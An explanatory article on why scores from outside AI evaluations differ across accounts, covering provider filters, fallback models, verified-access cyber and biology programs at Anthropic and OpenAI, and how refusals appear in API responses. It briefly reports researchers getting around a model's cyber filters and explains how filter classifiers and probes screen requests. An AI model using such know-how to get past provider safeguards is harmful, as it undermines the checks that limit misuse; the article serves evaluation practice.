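# Comparing third-party AI evaluations when accounts and filters differ

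## What an outside evaluator measures

Third-party evaluation means testing an AI model that someone else built. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train models and sell access to them. Outside organizations test these models and publish the scores, which customers, governments and researchers use to compare models from different companies. The testers rarely have a copy of the model. They open an account, send problems to the company's servers and score the responses. Those responses depend on the model, the filters the company runs around it, and what the company lets the account do. Two evaluators can therefore measure different things even if they test what looks like the same model and make no mistakes.

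### Benchmarks and the people who run them

A benchmark is a set of problems, called tasks, with a fixed way of marking the answers. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run every task several times. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for instance, has 89 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on this benchmark, averaged over five attempts at each task, or 445 attempts in all, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with two newer models.

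A leaderboard ranks models by such scores. Some leaderboards cover one benchmark and others merge several into an index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine benchmarks, weighted equally across knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The reader sees one number beside each model name. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, most people never read the method behind a headline figure and just compare it with the last one they saw.

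Outside evaluators range from companies to government bodies. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are companies that test models on many kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs some benchmarks itself and gathers other results from official leaderboards for researchers, practitioners and policymakers. The ARC Prize Foundation tests abstract reasoning with puzzles, some of which it keeps secret. METR and Apollo Research run safety evaluations in partnership with developers. Some governments have their own testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

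Most outside evaluators reach a model through its API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. They can also use the public app or a coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code, where the model reads files and runs commands. Another option is a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers models that other companies have built.

The route an evaluator uses to reach a model can affect the results. When Epoch AI tested GPT-OSS 120B, a model that anyone may host, it found that the model did equally well on Bedrock at all three of its effort settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that the service relaying the requests did not pass the setting on correctly. Outside evaluators have less information when only the developer controls the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that they often get only "black-box" access, meaning that they see the model's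 answers but none of its internals, and that even this access is at the developer's discretion.

### The served system

An outside evaluator tests the served system, which is everything that produces the answer the evaluator receives. It consists of the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training), the system prompt, the filters, the fallback rules and the account's permissions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), for example, draws a similar distinction, using "AI model" for the components considered apart from any deployment and "AI system" for a model within an application. Evaluators face a problem because parts of a served system can differ between two accounts that request the same model.

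The deepest layer is refusal training, in which the developer takes a model that has already learned its general abilities and trains it further to decline certain requests. This training changes the model's weights, so two accounts differ in this layer only if the provider serves them different versions of the model. Anthropic, for example, gives some external testers a version without harmlessness training, some a version with it, and some both. A version trained to comply, without the usual refusal training, is called a helpful-only model.

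The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It can change the model's behaviour considerably without changing its weights. When Anthropic tested its June 2026 models, it found that their replies to people talking about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and it largely fixed this by rewriting the system prompt of its claude.ai app. That prompt does not apply to the API, so an evaluator using the API would have tested the model without the fix.

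Provider-side filters are separate systems that screen requests or answers and can stop or redirect them. They are usually classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories (here, roughly "allowed" and "not allowed"). A model refuses a request after reading it, whereas a filter that screens requests acts earlier, so the question never reaches the model. The newest filters in Anthropic's June 2026 release screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and building frontier AI models, as well as for attempts to copy the model by harvesting its answers.

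When a filter is triggered, the user may get no answer or one from a fallback model, which replies in place of the requested model. The outcome can depend on the route as well as the account. Filters can also vary by access tier, a level of permission that a provider attaches to an account, organization or project. A higher tier may turn off one filter and leave another running.

Data-retention terms determine whether the provider keeps copies of what the evaluator sends. Unlike the other items on the list, they don't change the model's answers, but they can determine whether a test happens at all. ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree to keep no data, because stored copies of its private puzzles could end up in a later model's training data. Anthropic insisted on keeping all traffic to its June models for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests. The missing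 results therefore have nothing to do with reasoning ability.

### One model, two correct answers

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organizations that protect important software. The two models have the same weights. Fable 5 runs behind the new filters, with Opus 4.8 as its fallback model, while Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted "in some areas", according to the launch announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists two newer versions of Fable, but the June pair remains the clearest case because the same weights have scores under both names.

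On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The difference was much larger on offensive hacking. Anthropic called Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities the strongest of any model in the world, and reported that Fable 5, with its filters set to block, made no progress on the hacking tasks in Anthropic's tests. How good a model is at a task can therefore mean either its underlying capability, which is what it can do without provider-side filters, or its delivered performance, which is what a user on a stated access tier gets.

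For its own report, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to show underlying capability and Fable 5 to match the public's experience, and it labeled which was which. The summary of results gives only a Mythos 5 score for Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic questions) and only a Fable 5 score for the hardest part of the coding benchmark FrontierCode. A reader who combines the best figures for "the new Claude" therefore describes a model that no account provides. The name Mythos 5 is also slightly imprecise, because in the report it means the model without safeguards, whereas the first customers received it with only the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

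Someone judging what harm a model could do first needs to know its underlying capability, because filters can fail and thieves can steal weights. Anthropic thought that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the unfiltered biological abilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights. Its expert testers on biological weapons generally worked with a helpful-only version, which also removes the model's own refusals. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes how evaluators in general may deliberately relax safeguards to see behaviour that the safeguards would suppress, which creates risks of its own. The risk assessor then needs to know delivered performance too, since what an attacker gets from an ordinary account depends on how well the filters work.

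A buyer needs to know the delivered performance on the tier they will use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute, lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. In June 2026, Anthropic had Fable 5 pass most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. A specialist choosing a model for a biology laboratory that month could have learned very little from the Mythos 5 score on a biology benchmark, however accurate, about the answers the laboratory would receive.

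People who track AI progress mostly want to measure underlying capability. If a provider tightens its filters between two releases, scores may drop even though the models improved. A chart based on default access (what an ordinary paying account gets without special approval) would then show a slowdown that didn't happen. Someone studying how AI affects ordinary work might reasonably prefer that chart.

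When Fable 5 came out, evaluators disagreed about how to handle refusals and fallbacks to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, divides their approaches into "pure" evaluations, which tried to exclude Opus 4.8's answers, and "practical" ones, which treated refusals and fallbacks as part of the product. The article expresses doubt that bypassing the safeguards would resolve the disagreement, since the score would describe a version that the public cannot use. That objection is fair for a buyer but carries little weight for a risk assessor, who is asking about that version.

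An evaluator who takes the "pure" approach with an ordinary account can leave out the tasks that a filter affected, but cannot measure the model's underlying capability on those tasks, no matter how they analyze the other results.

### When two scores compare models

An evaluator can use two scores to compare models only if the other layers of the two served systems match, or if the evaluator knows how much the mismatched layers changed the result. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, Anthropic also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the same agent software but at a higher effort setting, and got 83%. Fable 5 beats that score by 1.3 points and Mythos 5 beats it by 5, although Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic attributes the gap between them to the fallback, but with only 89 tasks, chance may account for some of it. The five-point lead over GPT-5.5 is a clean comparison of weights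 only if OpenAI's own safeguards did not affect the GPT-5.5 run, or if somebody counted the tasks that they affected.

Anthropic published both scores, so a reader can estimate that Fable 5's filters, as they stood in June, lowered its score on this benchmark by about 3.7 points. The effect differs between tests, so no single correction converts filtered scores into unfiltered ones. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software engineering tasks, the same pair scored 80.3% and 80%, while on offensive hacking the filters eliminated the model's entire score.

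The conditions that must match also depend on the question. In a comparison of delivered performance, each provider's filters are part of what is being tested, so removing them would spoil the result. The access tiers must match, with default access compared against default access. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice on test conditions generally. It recommends always marking every model the same way and deciding how strictly to standardize prompts and settings based on what the evaluators want to learn.

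Artificial Analysis, which runs a leaderboard, commits to testing all models "under identical conditions", meaning the same prompts, temperature (a setting for how much randomness goes into an answer) and marking criteria. It controls all of these, but not the provider's filters. It acknowledges in its methodology that scores may suffer where a provider blocks a question, but calls the effect immaterial. For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) was more specific. It labelled the result as Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as fallback model, so readers can see which served system earned the score, and recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks.

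Two better-known problems can also distort scores. Test questions sometimes leak into a model's training data, which can raise its score on every account. Prompts and tools also vary between evaluators. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold, the software that operates a model as an agent, made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators can at least choose their own scaffold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, accepts that models from different providers may run with different settings if testers report the settings and the cost. But he means settings "available to all API users", which excludes a lifted filter because the provider lifts it only for accounts it has approved.

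## How verified-access programs change what an account can do

In verified-access programs, providers check a user's identity and purpose before approving their account for reduced filtering. These checks help because a request alone often doesn't reveal its purpose. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities (exploitable flaws) in code may own the code or plan to attack it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why the company's restrictions had been hindering legitimate security work.

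Approval changes the served system that an evaluator tests. How much it changes depends on the tier, the model and several settings that someone in the evaluator's organization has to switch on.

### OpenAI: from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. OpenAI intended the program to reduce the friction these safeguards caused for defenders. Those who needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI still barred everyone from stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorization.

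A model called GPT-5.4-Cyber followed. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access available to customers by May. Ordinary accounts got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with classifiers that blocked less. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version for work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points). OpenAI had trained this version mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test.

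OpenAI compared responses to similar requests at different access levels. It first asked for a working attack on a published flaw in widely used web software. On a default account, either a filter flagged the conversation or the model declined and offered something harmless, such as a script that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to try it on. OpenAI then asked for the attack to be run against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tried it on a local test service. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show roughly where it set the limits but not how often a real user would reach them.

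In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers with new names, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the system-level filters on general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Red gave access to models trained for cybersecurity, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI compared them on a set of requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

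- GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards completed 1.5% of the requests.
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red completed 95.0%.

Blue made almost no difference here because GPT-5.6 Sol's training still led it to refuse, and an account permission doesn't change the model's weights. The requests involved the most sensitive kinds of security work, so the result is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with the everyday defensive tasks it is for.

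GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on GPT-5.6 Sol but has had further training, so an evaluator who moves up a tier to measure Sol's underlying capability may end up measuring a different model. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one of OpenAI's tests of turning known flaws into working attacks, but worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributed the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports.

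The effect of a tier also varies between models. OpenAI's current help page lists reduced refusals under Blue for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue and need Red for reduced refusals. For three other models, including GPT-6 Astra, a Blue user gets reduced refusals only inside an organization that OpenAI has also approved for Red. Two Blue users requesting the same one of these models can therefore get different treatment because only one works for an organization with Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber requires its own approval, even for Red users.

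### Anthropic: from one level to three

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in spring 2026 with a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as a free program for security professionals whose legitimate work triggered the filters on Opus and Sonnet models. Selected organizations got access to the more capable Mythos models through a separate program, Project Glasswing. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the verification program would expand to Mythos.

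The expansion came on October 6. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, and the current help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), explains what each one permits:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to attacks, analysing malware, and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real.
- **Red Team Access** adds authorized attacks, including penetration testing and the development of exploits and offensive tools. A red team is a group that attacks an organization with its permission in order to test its defences.
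- **Specialized Access** is for authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and the systems that move money between banks, and for research into the most severe techniques.

Every tier includes recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but none includes Fable. Like the June pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, so a Fable user who passes verification moves to a model with a different name. Opus 5.5 keeps its name at every access level, from no approval to the highest tier. A reader can therefore tell from the label "Mythos" that the account had some special access, but can't tell from "Opus 5.5" whether it did.

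### Who can apply, and what the provider checks

Individuals can normally apply only for the lowest tier at either company. Anthropic asks them for government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity, and sign in with a physical security key. When OpenAI added the Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak in August, it offered both to approved individuals, but it now limits Red to organizations, with exceptions for some individuals.

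Organizations applying to Anthropic provide a legal name, an address and a registration number, and describe their security work. They also attest to certain security controls, which for Red Team Access include background checks and devices that the organization controls. Applicants must also show that they do this kind of work. A testing firm can use a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted report.

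Anthropic describes four kinds of applicant for Red Team Access: in-house red teams, established testing firms, smaller testing firms and government red teams. An organization that mainly benchmarks AI models doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. It could still apply for Defense Access, where Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, although high demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth with the US government.

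Access depends on more than competence. The October version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), also listed the legal environment an organization works in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic takes more care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Two equally skilled evaluators in different countries may therefore be unable to get the same tier, however good their applications are.

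### Where the permission sits

On business plans, providers usually approve an organization, their term for a customer's overall account. An organization contains smaller units, which OpenAI calls projects and Anthropic calls workspaces. An administrator then has to turn on the permission for particular units or users. This permission is an account flag, which is any account setting, visible to the user or not, that changes how the provider treats the account's requests.

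Approval alone doesn't change what an OpenAI account can do, because Daybreak is off by default. For API use, an owner of the organization has to enable it for a project other than the default one, and the change can take about 15 minutes to reach the servers. The evaluator's software must then specify the tier in its requests. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user has to turn on a switch.

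An evaluator could run a whole benchmark under default access while believing it was measuring the verified tier. If a request to GPT-6.1 Terra leaves out the tier, the model answers under standard safeguards. The same happens if the request goes through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's API interfaces, even from an approved project. OpenAI warns in its troubleshooting guide that seeing Terra in the list of models, or getting an ordinary response from it, doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on.

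In June, OpenAI told customers to reserve an organization or workspace for internal security work. A company that also serves customers through its API can now keep its existing organization and enable Daybreak only for internal projects.

Anthropic's business customers go through a similar process. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the company issues a grant to the organization, and the organization's administrator then assigns it to workspaces. Enterprise customers assign it to roles instead. On a Team plan, the grant applies to every user automatically, and individual subscribers don't need to do anything.

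The higher tiers also have seat limits of 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Every administrator of the organization counts towards the limit. If the organization exceeds it, all its workspaces lose the permission until the number comes back down. So adding a colleague to the account could in principle change the served system halfway through a long evaluation.

Sign-in rules may also force an evaluator to change its software. Benchmarking programs commonly identify themselves with an API key, a kind of password for software. Defense Access currently allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it won't allow any. The two higher tiers already require administrators to turn off API keys. Anthropic recommends an alternative that issues short-lived credentials to the evaluator's programs.

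#### Cloud platforms and coding tools

Approval works differently depending on where an evaluator uses the model. Anthropic offers all three tiers through its own API and several cloud services, but on Amazon Bedrock the program is open only to customers with an exemption from its data-retention rules. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the program normally requires. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers must turn on data sharing separately for each model and location they use. Mythos models become available on cloud platforms about five business days after approval, so an evaluator might be able to test them only through Anthropic during that week.

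Tools built by other companies can get Defense Access and Red Team Access but not Specialized Access. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces the instructions for one of these tools, the coding program Cursor. Enterprise customers set the permission separately for each group of users, so two employees using Cursor may have different filters.

OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced both Daybreak tiers for Bedrock in August. Bedrock customers request GPT-5.6 Sol under the Blue tier with a model identifier that contains "daybreak-blue". On OpenAI's own API, customers use the ordinary model name and specify the tier in a separate field. A log that records only model names would therefore show the tier on Bedrock but not on OpenAI's API.

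### Why an approved user can still be blocked

Many blocks after approval come from the settings just described. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide tells users to check that they are in the right organization, are using a key from the right project and have the correct tier enabled. Even when these settings are correct, a filter may stop, slow or redirect the request, or the model may respond but decline to help. Daybreak mainly relaxes the filters, and some of them stay on even under Red.

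Anthropic likewise warns that its filters may interrupt work that a tier permits, because it is still reducing false alarms. It also prohibits some activities on every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working), extortion and election interference. If a hacking benchmark includes a denial-of-service task, evaluators may be unable to use that task on any tier. So even an evaluation run on the highest tier may not measure a model's underlying capability.

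A task can also fall outside a program's subject. The Cyber Verification Program changes only cybersecurity filters, so a security firm with Specialized Access is still subject to Anthropic's biology filters. On a benchmark that covers several sciences, approval in one field may therefore raise only part of the score.

### Losing access

Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, so a customer may keep its account but lose some of what the account could do. At OpenAI, individuals can lose their approval without misusing anything, for example by removing their only qualifying security key. Restoring the key doesn't restore Daybreak access. They have to complete identity verification again, and OpenAI may turn them down.

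OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after correcting a technical error in its verification process. It apologized and asked the affected users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

Governments can also intervene. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page includes an announcement that Mythos 5 was unavailable, and a later one that export controls had been lifted and access restored for a set of US organizations. An evaluator who planned to repeat a Mythos 5 test during that period would have had to wait, regardless of its standing with Anthropic.

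### Separate programs for biology

In biology, as in cybersecurity, useful and dangerous work can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. An update in August relaxed Fable 5's broad biology filters and let through many more harmless questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

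Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August that the first participants had enrolled, while other biologists and chemists remained limited to Opus-class models. Participants get Mythos with filters suited to professional research, but safeguards in other fields stay on.

As a result, the name Mythos 5.2 also refers to more than one served system. A security firm may have the version that answers hacking questions but filters biology, while a drug company has roughly the reverse. Anthropic's product page lists Mythos 5.2 scores of 76.3% on a hacking benchmark and 85.1% on a protein design benchmark. A customer in only one of the two programs probably won't get both results from its own account.

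OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organizations, but not individuals, to apply to use its general models for legitimate biological work. Applicants must have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The agreement also covers insider controls, including a named person who oversees access, and requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

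OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* describes a separate application for organizations that need the company's most capable biology model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a "less restricted version" of its services to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A report that an evaluator had "trusted access for biology" at OpenAI would therefore not identify the program, and might not identify the model.

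### Benchmarking and publishing under these programs

The public help pages for Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program don't mention benchmarking or set rules on publishing scores, but applicants to Anthropic's program accept further terms when they apply. OpenAI's biology terms are public and contain no rule on either point, but they limit customers to the activities described in their approved application. An organization that plans to run benchmarks would be wise to say so in its application.

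The restriction on working for others is the most likely to affect evaluators. Both cyber programs are for internal use by default. Anthropic requires separate approval before customers use their access to do security work for clients, and OpenAI doesn't allow customers to extend Daybreak to third parties. An evaluator that runs a hacking benchmark on its own computers and publishes the result seems to be within these rules. How they apply is less clear when a client pays the evaluator to run the test, or when the evaluator lets outside developers submit their own agents.

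At least one participant publishes results. Sunglasses, which joined the program in April, has a public log titled *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that lists six evaluation runs and a summary report covering four Claude models. The log doesn't establish that Anthropic gave permission to publish or that it would allow every kind of result.

Data retention is another obstacle for evaluators with secret test questions. Anthropic requires participants to let it keep data, unless they already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. OpenAI handles retention separately, so approval for Daybreak doesn't change whether OpenAI has agreed to store nothing. An organization such as ARC Prize, which insists on such an agreement, might be able to use one company's program but not the other's, even if both offered the same permissions.

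### Similar names, different permissions

OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access both serve organizations that carry out authorized attacks. Red Team Access relaxes the filters on the models it covers. Daybreak Red does this for OpenAI's general models and also gives access to models with different training. An evaluator who compared GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red with Opus 5.5 under Red Team Access would be comparing a specialist model with a general one, which might explain any difference in the scores.

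The lower tiers don't match either. Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, while Daybreak Blue leaves OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models under standard safeguards. The companies may also disagree about what counts as defence. Anthropic places exploit development in Red Team Access. In a May demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write a working exploit at the middle access level, which the company recommended for most defenders. The same benchmark task might be allowed in the tier for ordinary defenders at one company but require the red-team tier at the other.

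An evaluator approved by a company may still not have that company's highest tier of access. The table shows what different users got when they requested three models by name for cybersecurity work in late 2026. An "anonymous account" here is an ordinary account whose owner has not gone through verification.

| Account | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous account | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Safeguards that block most cybersecurity work |
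| Verified individual | Reduced refusals with Blue switched on | Standard safeguards, even with Blue | Reduced blocking for defensive work (Defense Access) |
| Verified company | Reduced refusals with Blue switched on | Reduced refusals only with Red approved and switched on | Reduced blocking for defensive work, or also for authorized attacks if it has Red Team Access |
| Government partner | Depends on the tier approved, through a separate application route | Depends on the tier approved, with Red needed for reduced refusals | Red Team Access for an approved government red team; Specialized Access for approved tests of critical systems |

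## What happens to a request that a filter stops

Suppose an evaluator with an ordinary account tests Claude Fable 5 on a hacking benchmark. In one task, the model must write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for a small program supplied with the task. The evaluator's script sends the request to Anthropic's API, where a filter flags it. The script may then receive either a refusal or a fallback model's answer. For a short time in June 2026, Anthropic also had a policy of weakening some of Fable 5's answers without telling the user.

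An evaluator can account for a refusal or a handover to another model only if the evaluation script checks the part of the response that indicates it.

### Why filters block harmless requests

A classifier typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the provider blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Out of 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, a high threshold might block 20 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones. A lower threshold might block 99 of the harmful requests, but also 800 harmless ones. A provider that worries a lot about the last few harmful requests will accept the extra false alarms.

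Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filters block even though they are probably harmless. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

Anthropic later published the four categories of cybersecurity work that it trains these filters to distinguish. "Dual use" means the work can help both attackers and defenders.

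| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, denial-of-service attacks, moving stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
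| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

The exploit in the example counts as high-risk dual use, so the evaluator should expect the filter to block the request. It is harder to predict whether the filter will block a request in the low-risk category, such as a benchmark task that asks only for the flaw, without an exploit.

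Because the filters block some fairly easy work out of caution, Fable 5 can lose points on tasks that weaker models solve. In June, Amazon researchers got around the filters and had Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same ones. It described this as routine defensive work that the filters block only out of caution, but it still trained a new filter to stop the technique the researchers had used. On a benchmark of such tasks, Fable 5 could score below all three models.

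According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. In Claude Code, the first request of a session contains information about the project folder, so a folder of hacking exercises may trigger a filter before the evaluator has asked for anything unusual.

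*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how this screening works in Opus 5. A small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anything the probe flags goes to a second model that judges both the request and the answer. Because the checks include the answer, the filter can block a request after the model has started writing.

Filters are more likely to block at least one request in a long task, because an agent sends a new request at almost every step. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being blocked, a 50-request task would have about a 40% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.99^50). Real requests aren't independent, since each one usually repeats the earlier conversation, but a filter that blocks few requests can still affect a large share of tasks.

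### A refusal that looks like a normal response

A web server usually returns an error code when a request fails, but a refusal from Fable 5 arrives with code 200, which means success. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the evaluator's software has to check whether the `stop_reason` field contains the word "refusal". If the filter blocked the request before the answer started, the response has no text.

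A second field gives the category of the refusal:

- `cyber` is for requests that could enable cyberattacks.
- `bio` is for requests that could enable biological harm.
- `frontier_llm` is for requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model.
- `reasoning_extraction` is for requests that ask the model to copy its internal reasoning into the answer.
- `general_harms` is for other areas of Anthropic's usage policy.

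The category can also be empty, so a script that looks for one of these five values will miss some refusals. Software that counts errors will miss every refusal. In a batch of requests submitted to Anthropic, even a refused request has the result type "succeeded".

The reasoning category can affect benchmarks on harmless subjects. Evaluators often ask a model to write out its reasoning before its final answer, and Anthropic lists a scratchpad section and a "reasoning" field among the common causes of these refusals. The filter could therefore stop ordinary mathematics problems because of the template around each question. This category has no recommended fallback model, and Anthropic advises users to change the prompt. If an evaluator changes it only for Claude, the models no longer all receive the same prompt.

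### Handover to a fallback model

On the API, a refusal is final unless the evaluator has turned on fallback. The evaluator can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three models to try in order. Under Anthropic's current routing for Fable, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers flagged requests about biology and frontier AI development. One run labelled "Fable 5" could therefore contain answers from three models. Anthropic can change this routing, so naming the fallback model makes a test easier to repeat.

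If Opus 4.8 answers the exploit request, its name appears in the response's `model` field. A marker in the content shows where the handover happened, which models were involved and which category caused it. A list called `usage.iterations` records every attempt. In Anthropic's example, it shows no output from Fable 5, then 264 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from Opus 4.8.

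Turning on fallback doesn't guarantee an answer, because Opus 4.8 may block the request too. The original refusal also comes back if the account has reached its rate limit for Opus 4.8, which is the maximum amount of work it can send the model in a given period. An evaluator who runs hundreds of tasks at once could therefore get refusals where a slower run would get answers from Opus 4.8. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to requests that a tool makes on its own, so agents that pass work to other agents need extra care.

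#### When the block comes partway through an answer

A filter may stop Fable 5 halfway through writing an exploit. Without fallback, the evaluator receives a refusal along with the partial exploit, which Anthropic advises discarding.

With fallback, the result depends on whether the script uses streaming, where text arrives as the model produces it. On a streamed request, Opus 4.8 continues from the text Fable 5 has already written. On a non-streamed request, the API removes that text and Opus 4.8 starts again without seeing it. The same task, model and account can therefore produce an answer written by both models or by Opus 4.8 alone. An answer written by both is hard to credit to either, even with a complete log.

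#### When later requests skip the requested model

After a handover, the API records which model answered. For about an hour, it can send later requests in the same conversation straight to Opus 4.8 without trying Fable 5. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and it is meant to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail again.

Fable 5 hasn't refused these later requests, so their responses contain no handover marker. The evaluator has to identify them from the `model` field and from `usage.iterations`, which has an entry for the fallback model but none for Fable 5. Sticky routing isn't guaranteed, and the API may try Fable 5 again at any point, so the model can change more than once during a task.

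The API identifies the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its text, and keeps the record for the whole organization. If an evaluator repeats a task within the hour and the second attempt starts with exactly the same text, it could match the record from the first and go directly to Opus 4.8. The evaluator would then probably treat the two attempts as independent when they are not.

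#### How a careless script misreads the results

These are the mistakes a script might make if it saves only the text of the answer and the name of the model it asked for:

| What happened | What the script records | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's filter blocked the request before any output | Fable 5 tried the task and failed | `stop_reason` |
| The filter blocked the answer halfway through | Fable 5 gave a poor answer, or a correct one if the fragment is enough | `stop_reason` |
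| Opus 4.8 answered from the beginning | Fable 5 gave Opus 4.8's answer | `model` and the handover marker |
| Opus 4.8 finished a streamed answer | Fable 5 wrote the whole answer | The handover marker and `usage.iterations` |
| Sticky routing sent a later request to Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 answered it | `model` and `usage.iterations` |
| Opus 4.8 had reached its rate limit | Fable 5 failed, although fallback was on | `stop_reason` and a field recommending a model to retry |

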